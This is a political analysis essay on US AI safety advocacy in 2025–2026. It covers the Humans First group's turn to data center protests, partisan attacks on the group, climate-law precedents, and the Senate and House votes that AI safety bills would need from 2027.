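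His administration had begun to change earlier. By the summer, Sacks had stepped back to an advisory role, Krishnan had left, and the administration had imposed export controls on models it considered dangerous. Leicht told ChinaTalk that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had become closely involved because AI's hacking abilities alarmed them. Bessent became involved after worried banks contacted the Treasury.

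The administration therefore became more willing to restrict AI models in the same months that Democrats were making data centers a campaign issue. If partisan views on data centers spread easily to AI safety, Republican officials should have become less willing to restrict them. They may have seen hacking as a national security issue, separate from the warnings of AI safety groups, which would explain why a fight over farmland and electricity bills did not affect them.

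Trump still does not support AI safety laws. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). He repeatedly objects that regulation is bad and that China might win, and AI safety groups would have to answer both objections even if they took no part in opposing data centers.

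## Humans First: an AI safety project that turned to data centers

Humans First is the closest thing to a test of whether joining data center opponents makes AI safety look more left-wing. It began as an AI safety project and took up data centers a few months later, so we can compare what its critics said before and after. Its chair, Amy Kremer, should also have been hard to portray as a leftist, since she co-founded Women for Trump and helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. She did not take part in the attack.

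### One group with two wings

Humans First grew out of conversations between Joe Allen, the *War Room* contributor who opposes transhumanism, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that studies AI risks and has a lobbying arm. Transformer reports that Allen met two CAIS leaders, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, in 2025. Allen thought their warnings were compelling enough to build a popular movement on, though he was never convinced that AI would ruin humanity. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First, and CAIS gave the group a loan.

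Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan group with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, ran the left wing. Kremer, who ran the right wing, had become known in the Tea Party, a right-wing protest movement against taxes and government overreach that emerged in 2009. Brendan Steinhauser, another Tea Party organizer who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, had recommended her when CAIS staff asked who could mobilize conservatives.

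Data centers were a minor topic at first. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, the group campaigned mainly to get politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their investors. In Florida, Kremer led supporters to the house speaker's office to demand a vote on Ron DeSantis's AI bill, which would stop children from using companion chatbots without a parent's permission.

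The two wings already worked mostly separately. A reporter for Spitfire News attended a town hall in a Manhattan church where all three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organizing and the audience seemed mostly liberal. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak.

Half an hour into that meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared an essay attacking the group, which he called "a censorship power play". His post got more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk shared it too. In the essay, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel claimed that effective altruists had created Humans First to sell their agenda to conservatives.

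Schachtel makes the same case in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, where he calls that agenda a "censorship power play dressed up in safety language". After Sanders's moratorium proposal, the LessWrong writer feared that opponents would say almost the same thing word for word, but with environmentalism in place of censorship. Schachtel based his accusation on the group's founders and the donors behind CAIS, without needing to cite data centers.

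### A conservative group asks Trump to vet AI models

Exactly a month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the joint group had been a great idea in theory, but that the left and right spoke and worked too differently. She also told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust their leaders, which is hard when those leaders have official ties to political opponents.

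According to Transformer, the attacks also played a significant role. Trump listened to several of the critics, and he tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. The two explanations overlap, because an attack from the White House's AI czar is one reason conservatives might stop trusting a group with a left-wing faction.

The left wing was supposed to become a separate organization. By August the separation was still under way, and McCoy had left. Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, left because of the split.

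The conservative group's first big project was a letter to Trump in May, unrelated to data centers, from more than 60 of his allies, including Steve Bannon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted the government to test the most powerful AI models and approve them before release. They argued that systems that could help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure deserved the same care as nuclear systems and aviation. Even administration officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring approval.

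The letter made a central AI safety demand in America First language. Its signers included people from AI safety groups, such as Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The day the letter appeared, the Washington Examiner asked whether Kremer was the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had launched. It quoted another America First group, the Bull Moose Project, which accused effective altruists of hiring Republicans "to provide them cover".

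### The turn to data centers

In June Humans First announced a national day of protest against data centers. Kremer told Axios that no issue was making the conservative base angrier. She said the protests would oppose the expansion of data centers and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them".

Humans First makes the same connection on its website. It lists seven risks of AI, starting with mass surveillance and job loss and ending with existential risk, and tells readers that companies are training AI systems in buildings their communities never agreed to host. But the group prefers local control to a national moratorium, and Kremer also opposes statewide moratoriums like New York's.

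Even a sympathetic journalist confused the two causes. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*, published the day before the protests, describes the May letter as a plea to slow data center construction, although the sentence it quotes is about vetting AI models. This is only one article, but it shows how campaigning against data centers can change what people think a group's earlier AI safety work was about.

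### A day of small protests

Opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states on July 18, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). An earlier Reuters story, carried by KSL as *Data center protests go national as backlash grows*, reported plans for protests in at least 125 locations, but a summary above the story wrongly describes these as protests that had already taken place. Humans First had announced only 13 locations in June, and three days before the event it expected protests in 37 states, according to Plautz (2026), in *The right rises against data centers*.

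Most of the protests that journalists described were small. About a dozen people came in Atlanta, another dozen in Tyler, Texas, and more than 30 in Kenilworth, New Jersey. An organizer counted around 50 in California's Imperial County. Nobody published a national total, but if the average was between 12 and 30, the day drew roughly 1,700 to 4,300 people. That is many times more than the 200 at the San Francisco protest in March, although far fewer of them were there because of AI risk.

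Of the 58 protests that Reuters lists in six states, 50 were in the five states that Trump won in 2024, including 18 in Texas. But a protest in a Republican state can have a left-wing organizer, and the people who came had mixed politics. Ivan DelSol, who helped lead the Imperial County protest, leans left. Eva Cardona, who organized the one in Tyler, called herself a "political nomad" and said the rapid growth of unregulated AI had alarmed her.

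In Kenilworth, residents were fighting a data center that CoreWeave was building on a former pharmaceutical site. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes Jennifer Wilkes, a Trump supporter, getting along with Tony Faber, who runs a regular anti-Trump protest and wore a "Free Palestine" shirt. Wilkes had never heard of Humans First or effective altruism. When the reporter raised the possibility that someone was secretly directing the opposition, she called the idea of astroturf "asinine" and said she belonged to about six volunteer groups in New Jersey.

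Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the Kenilworth protest, didn't know that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally until a journalist told her that day. Some progressives had emailed her beforehand, worried that Humans First also supported causes they opposed, including immigration raids, but she went ahead. The protesters Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The group had invited local activists to register their own protests, so it was lending its name and publicity to people who were already organizing.

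People who don't know that an AI safety organization is behind a protest can't easily connect AI safety with the politics of the protesters next to them, but they may not hear much about AI safety either. One sign in Fredericksburg, Virginia, read "We thrive on water not data," an objection that would apply even if AI posed no danger.

### Thirty-five stops on a bus

The bus tour in September gave the group more control over its message. Kremer, who had led national bus tours for the Tea Party, was now a Georgia member of the Republican National Committee (Talcott, 2026, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*). The tour began in Texas on September 12, less than two weeks after Trump had told communities to "let Data Reign". According to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026), that message frustrated some of his followers. Meanwhile, an industry-backed group was preparing to spend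 $50 million defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

On September 30 the bus reached Box Elder County, Utah, its 29th stop. KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City* quotes Kylie Kremer, a senior adviser to the group: "we're not even anti-data center." She wanted local people to have a say. Cathy Latham, the group's Texas director, had joined because she was worried about AI. The speakers asked for stronger guardrails on AI and more public involvement in construction. The developer's chief executive replied that he agreed public sentiment mattered, which was easy to say because nobody on the bus was asking him to cancel the project.

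### What the critics knew and what they inferred

The case against Humans First mixes facts with guesses about motives.

| Accusation | What reporters or critics documented | What critics inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists created it | Two CAIS employees incorporated it, and CAIS lent it money | They meant to deceive conservatives |
| Dustin Moskovitz pays for it | His foundation gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 | Some of that money reached Humans First |
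| The left runs it | It used a progressive organizing platform, and McCoy and a former climate organizer held senior roles in March | The left still controlled it after April |

Humans First's funding is the hardest part to judge. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the group had taken nothing from Moskovitz and that he had not given to CAIS for several years. Even if so, CAIS may have been able to afford the loan partly because of his foundation's earlier grants. Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan and would not say how large it was. If Humans First never repays it, the loan will amount to a donation from an AI safety organization. That would confirm where the group's early support came from, but not that anyone at CAIS controls what Kremer says.

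CAIS denied that the effective altruism movement had influenced it to plant conservatives in the group. It wrote that "the less influence" the movement had on AI safety, the better.

The evidence about the platform is weak. In June Parker Thayer, an investigator at the conservative Capital Research Center, noticed that the group's privacy policy mentioned Action Network, which markets itself as a tool for building progressive power. In *Fake MAGA?*, for the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien found it hard to imagine a right-wing organization choosing this service. But the group had a left wing until April and could simply have kept the software it started with.

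Berrien also got the order of events wrong. Humans First called itself nonpartisan first and conservative later, but the article treats the nonpartisan description, which NBC reported in March, as a retreat from the group's America First position. McCoy's work for Harris was relevant to who had founded the group but poor evidence about who was running the protests in July.

Other accusations went well beyond these facts. The investor Marc Andreessen amplified a thread that alleged Humans First was really a socialist group opposed to immigration enforcement. A Republican consultant claimed that protesters in one of the group's photos were AI-generated, which appears to be false.

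### Did data centers make the attacks worse?

Humans First was accused of being a left-wing front at least two months before it turned to data centers, so the alliance did not cause the accusation. An AI safety group with the same founders and the same loan would probably have faced the same accusation even if it had never mentioned data centers.

But the turn to data centers gave critics new material. In March they had complained about censorship and effective altruism. In June Berrien added that water, energy and noise had historically mattered more to environmentalists and left-leaning groups than to Republicans, which is close to the attack the LessWrong writer predicted. On July 23, five days after the protests, the conservative site Townhall published *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026).

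Liberals had also brought anti-Trump signs to some of the protests, which made the accusation easier to believe. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, answered that Trump's movement had always grown by converting people. But these liberals were there to oppose a data center, and nothing suggests they were becoming Republicans.

Transformer concludes that the conservative relaunch, if anything, intensified criticism from the right and that the turn to data centers added to the tension. That seems right, but we can't tell how much of the increase the data centers caused. Humans First had become much more visible by July, and a group that holds 142 protests will attract more critics than one that fills a church hall. The midterms were also approaching, and the industry was spending more to defend itself. Sacks's post, which may well be the most widely seen attack on the group, came before any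 of this.

Kremer's reputation did not protect the group. Free-market conservatives disliked her style of politics, and in May a leader of the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the industry's political network, likened her to a Frenchman who led the storming of the Bastille. A White House adviser called the group a fraud. Survey experiments have found that an unexpected messenger can be persuasive, but participants don't usually hear such attacks on the messenger's organization.

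Her leadership also put off people on the left, including the progressives who emailed Spaziani. The Spitfire News reporter worried that Trump and DeSantis would be the ones enforcing any law the alliance won, and repeated a suspicion that CAIS's warnings of extinction serve the biggest AI companies. The group's origins in CAIS made it suspect to both sides, because Sacks's allies thought CAIS was trying to hobble those same companies.

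Not all conservatives rejected the group. A Fox News article about the bus tour, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026), introduced Kremer by her Tea Party credentials, and Fox News later publicized the group's analysis of county election results. The White House kept its distance, as Axios reported, but this may have had little to do with data centers, because the May letter had already asked for more than the White House wanted to give.

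Nobody seems to have measured what Republican voters thought of Humans First, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. We know what investors, columnists and officials said about the group, and that many of the protesters barely knew it existed. A useful poll would ask Republicans whether they had heard of it, which party they associated it with and whether they supported testing AI models. Without such a poll, we can say that the alliance gave hostile commentators another argument, but not that it reduced conservative support for AI safety.

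Humans First would be a limited test even with such a poll. It changed its leadership, political identity and main issue within about three months, so any effect could come from any or all of these changes. Its origins and chair are also unusual, so another group might fare differently.

### Joint groups, separate groups and single demands

A joint group like the original Humans First can show publicly that the left and right agree, but its members must also answer for one another's pasts. Conservatives asked about McCoy's work for Harris, and progressives could ask about Kremer's role on January 6. Because the group's two wings were already speaking to different audiences, it took on this risk without bringing many conservatives and liberals together.

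Separate groups avoid some of these awkward questions. After the split, Kremer could tell conservatives that she worked only with people who shared their politics. But Transformer suspects the new structure may operate much like the old one, and critics can still trace both groups to CAIS. The arrangement also requires both groups to survive, and by August only the conservative one was active.

Public First Action does something similar with campaign money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a bipartisan nonprofit tied to a political committee that supports Republicans, one that supports Democrats and a third that is bipartisan. This arrangement may be easier than running separate protest movements, because a candidate can accept help from the Republican committee without meeting anyone from the Democratic one. But it would not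 satisfy critics like the Bull Moose Project, who regard a shared donor as proof that the Republican half is only for show.

In the loosest arrangement, organizations keep their own names, leaders and donors and agree on a single text or demand. In January 2026 about 90 political and civic leaders met in New Orleans to draft a declaration on keeping AI under human control. Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the Progressive Democrats of America all signed it. The Future of Life Institute lists the Congress of Christian Leaders and the American Federation of Teachers among the supporters of its shared principles.

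Schachtel also attacked the declaration, calling it the product of "carefully engineered gatherings". But he conceded that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI might be genuine, because they had held them for years and had only signed a document, whereas Allen had taken a job. A critic determined to find a conspiracy therefore had less evidence for one when conservatives kept their own organizations.

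The July protests were closer to this arrangement than to a merger, since local groups organized them and Humans First supplied the date and the publicity. Wilkes and Faber could stand together in Kenilworth because they had to agree only about CoreWeave. For an AI safety group that wants to work with data center opponents, this arrangement looks like the safest option. But it also gives the group the least influence over what everyone else says, and a demand narrow enough for both Wilkes and Faber to support may leave out AI safety altogether.

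## How far a party label hinders lawmaking

The fourth claim behind the worry is that a party label would make AI safety laws harder to pass. But a party that adopts an issue also gains a reason to act on it. Climate policy offers a test, because Democrats have twice tried to pass a major climate law when they held both Congress and the presidency and the parties disagreed about climate change.

### The climate bill that failed and the one that passed

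In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. Only 8 of the 178 Republicans voted for the bill. The Senate never voted on it, and Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010.

Partisanship hurt the bill, but Democrats also disagreed among themselves. For several months they held 60 Senate seats, enough to end a filibuster, the tactic that lets a minority of senators block most bills. If united, they could have passed the bill without any Republican votes. But 44 House Democrats had voted against it, and several Democratic senators from states that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry also had doubts.

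In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included about $370 billion for energy and climate. No Republican in either chamber voted for it, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. Democrats avoided the filibuster by using budget reconciliation, a procedure for taxes and spending that requires only a simple majority. They could use reconciliation because the law mostly paid people and companies to cut emissions, whereas the 2009 bill would have forced them to.

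Republicans then used the same procedure to undo much of the law. The tax and spending bill that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, ended the tax credit for electric cars that September. New wind and solar projects could still get credits if they started construction within a year or began operating by the end of 2027. In March, 21 House Republicans had signed a letter defending the energy credits, which were helping to pay for factories in Republican districts. Almost all of the signers voted for the bill. Credits for nuclear and geothermal power, which have more Republican supporters, lasted longer.

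A party that owns an issue can therefore pass a very large law when it governs, but the law may not outlast its majority. The electric car credit lasted about three years. It did some good, since the cars people bought and the factories companies built are still there.

AI safety advocates would find the 2022 strategy hard to copy, though. Congress could use reconciliation to fund a government testing laboratory or tax AI companies. But Senate rules let members strike out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would almost certainly include a requirement to test models before release. A law with that requirement would normally need 60 votes.

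### Ninety-nine senators against one provision

Senators agreed about AI even though they divided almost completely by party over climate and taxes. On July 1, they voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the 2025 bill. A few hours later, they passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50.

The 99 senators who voted to remove the ban on state AI regulation agreed less than the count suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, had negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on AI imitations of musicians. When she withdrew her support, the ban no longer had enough votes, and Cruz voted to remove it. Republicans were too divided to stop states from regulating AI, but that doesn't mean most of them wanted regulation.

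That November Republicans tried again, hoping to attach similar language to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The next attempt was bipartisan. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of national AI rules that would override some state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Much of the resistance came from Trahan's own side. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The labor federation AFL-CIO, the American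 Civil Liberties Union and the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed overriding state laws.

Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, did want to override them, but he planned to wait for a bill from the House energy committee. The draft had a sponsor from each party, but neither party's most important members on the subject supported it.

### California and New York

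Two of the state laws that Congress might override cover frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. California's law, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law in New York that December.

The votes were less similar. California's Senate, which had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, gave its bill final approval by 29 to 8, probably close to a party-line vote. New York's bill passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and 16 of the 47 Republican assembly members must have voted for it.

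Both bills became law, and Republicans had too few seats in either state to stop them. The most serious obstacles were Democratic governors. Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill in 2024, and Hochul signed New York's bill only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. In a state that Democrats dominate, a Democratic label hinders an AI safety bill very little, and an AI safety group may achieve more by lobbying the governor than by lobbying Republicans.

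### Bills with sponsors from both parties

In July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the June proposal. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill would still replace what its sponsors call a patchwork of state rules. Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors, and in November her office released a summary of an updated version.

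*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes two other bills. One, from Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. The other, from Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate.

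The sponsors were still promoting these bills in September, six months after Sanders announced his data center moratorium, and Hawley was asking for a vote. This suggests that Sanders's campaign had not made AI safety politically risky for Republicans to support, because Hawley and Moran should have been among the first to become cautious if it had. But the two may be unusual, and a news story would not mention Republicans who quietly decided against joining them.

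The bills stalled mainly because Republican leaders did not want to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would do nothing about AI before the election, and Trump was even more dismissive.

An idea can evidently interest Trump even if it comes from Sanders. In June, Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies so that the public could share the profits and block harmful decisions. Within days, Roll Call reports, Trump said he would meet with companies to discuss government stakes, though he was talking about sharing the money rather than making AI safer.

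### The votes Democrats will have in January 2027

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, including two held by independents, and probably 259 of the 435 seats in the House, as Stevenson reports in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* They will decide which bills get hearings and votes, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep an AI bill off the floor. But they will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they will need 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans, assuming every member votes and no Democrat defects.

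Solender notes that Congress tends to cooperate after a crisis, and cites laws from 2021 and 2022 on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety. The table compares the Republican votes for those laws and for the two climate bills with the votes Democrats will need.

| Bill or threshold | Republican senators | House Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions cap, 2009 | No vote | 8 of 178 (4%) |
| Infrastructure, 2021 | 19 of 50 (38%) | 13 of 213 (6%) |
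| Gun safety, 2022 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 14 of about 210 (7%) |
| Semiconductors, 2022 | 17 of 50 (34%) | 24 of about 210 (11%) |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | 0 of 50 | 0 of about 210 |
| Needed to end a filibuster, 2027 | 4 of 44 (9%) | None |
| Needed to override a veto, 2027 | 11 of 44 (25%) | 31 of 176 (18%) |

A law on a partisan issue is harder to pass, but it can still pass, especially if it is modest and follows a disaster. If Republican senators supported an AI testing law at the rate House Republicans supported the 2009 climate bill, it would get about two of their votes and fail. But 15 Republican senators voted for a fairly modest gun law after a mass shooting at a Texas elementary school, even though gun control had divided the parties for decades.

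A veto is a bigger problem. All three bipartisan laws won a large enough share of Republican senators to override one, but none won a large enough share of House Republicans. The comparison is rough because President Biden supported those laws. Some House Republicans may have voted no to deny him a victory, but those who voted yes did not have to defy a president of their own party.

Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, when 109 House Republicans voted to pass the annual defense bill he had vetoed in December 2020. Conditions for an override were unusually favorable, because Trump had just lost an election and the bill included pay for the armed forces. Still, the override supports a suggestion by Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who told Reuters that Democrats could put AI rules into routine bills that Congress must pass every year. Mills also thinks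 a crisis could overcome Trump's opposition, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

A requirement to test AI models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or bioweapons would fit naturally into a defense bill, much more so than a halt to data center construction. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, national security testing was more popular with Republicans than with Democrats.

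### Durable rules or a committed party

People who want AI safety to stay bipartisan usually want more than one law. The LessWrong writer who criticized Sanders's moratorium, for example, hopes for a verified international ban on superintelligence. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and other governments would probably need to believe that the next president would honor it before they restrained their own AI companies. They have reason to doubt that, because the United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump.

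Lieu makes a more practical case for consensus. He agreed with Trahan that regulating AI was urgent, but told Roll Call that a bill can't advance without support from members and outside groups.

The opposing view is that time is short and one committed party is more useful than two lukewarm ones. Few politicians say this outright, but John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, comes close in a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for Senate majority leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He names AI safety as one of three priorities on which Democrats have two years to prove themselves, and proposes a select committee on AI, partly to establish Democrats as "the party Americans trust". Hashim's case for a populist wave is similar but doesn't require the wave to belong to one party.

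Past bipartisan efforts give this view some support. In 2023 Schumer, then the majority leader, brought senators of both parties together to work on AI, much of it behind closed doors. The main product was a list of priorities in 2024, not binding rules for AI companies. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, consider the effort a missed opportunity, but they blame the secrecy rather than the cooperation. A party that has promised voters action has a stronger reason to hold a vote. Hickok and Rotenberg also cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice.

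But urgency is a weak reason to rely on Democrats alone. Trump will be president until January 2029 and can veto any bill that only Democrats support, so such a bill can't help if AI becomes dangerous before then. If the danger comes later, Democrats could try to pass a law in 2029, provided they win the presidency and keep Congress, but under current rules they would still need 60 Senate votes.

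They could also change those rules. Van Hollen wants to overhaul congressional procedures so that companies' opposition can't hold up bills indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). If the Senate needed only 51 votes to pass any law, a party label would matter less while Democrats governed but more afterward, because Republicans could then repeal AI safety rules as easily as they repealed the electric car credit.

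The two strategies can also work together. Van Hollen is running as the more aggressive candidate on AI, yet *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wants to pass bipartisan bills and create a bipartisan joint committee. A committed Democratic leader can schedule the vote that Johnson would not, and a few Republicans like Hawley can supply the votes to end a filibuster. This becomes harder if Democrats present AI safety as their own achievement, because a Republican who joins them is then helping the other party keep its promises.

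Hickenlooper's letter also shows how a party can merge the two causes without help from activists. One paragraph moves from families' energy bills to farmers' fears about data centers and water, and then to experts' warnings of a catastrophic incident. Democratic leaders already plan bills on both data center costs and AI testing. If Republicans come to see these as one Democratic program, AI safety groups will face the same problem whether or not they attended county hearings on data centers.

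### Policies that need Republicans most

How much a party label would hinder an AI safety group depends on the group's goal. The table assumes that Democrats are united in support and most Republicans are opposed.

| Goal from January 2027 | Republican votes needed | Trump's agreement needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings and subpoenas for AI executives | None | No |
| Stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws | None | No |
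| Money for government testing, or a tax on AI companies | None, if it passes through reconciliation | Yes |
| Mandatory testing, audits or new liability rules | 4 senators | Yes |
| The same rules over a veto | 11 senators and 31 representatives | No |
| A treaty to limit advanced AI | 11 senators | Yes |

A group that mainly wants to protect California's law from Congress can tolerate a Democratic label for the next two years, although the label might hurt if Republicans regain control. A group that wants a treaty can't tolerate the label even for that long. A group that wants mandatory testing is in between, and four senators is few enough that losing even one or two potential supporters could matter.

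Hickenlooper wants Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their successors. Van Hollen wants to ban it where it could let AI evade human control. A domestic ban would need votes from the same four Republican senators as a testing law, plus Trump's signature.
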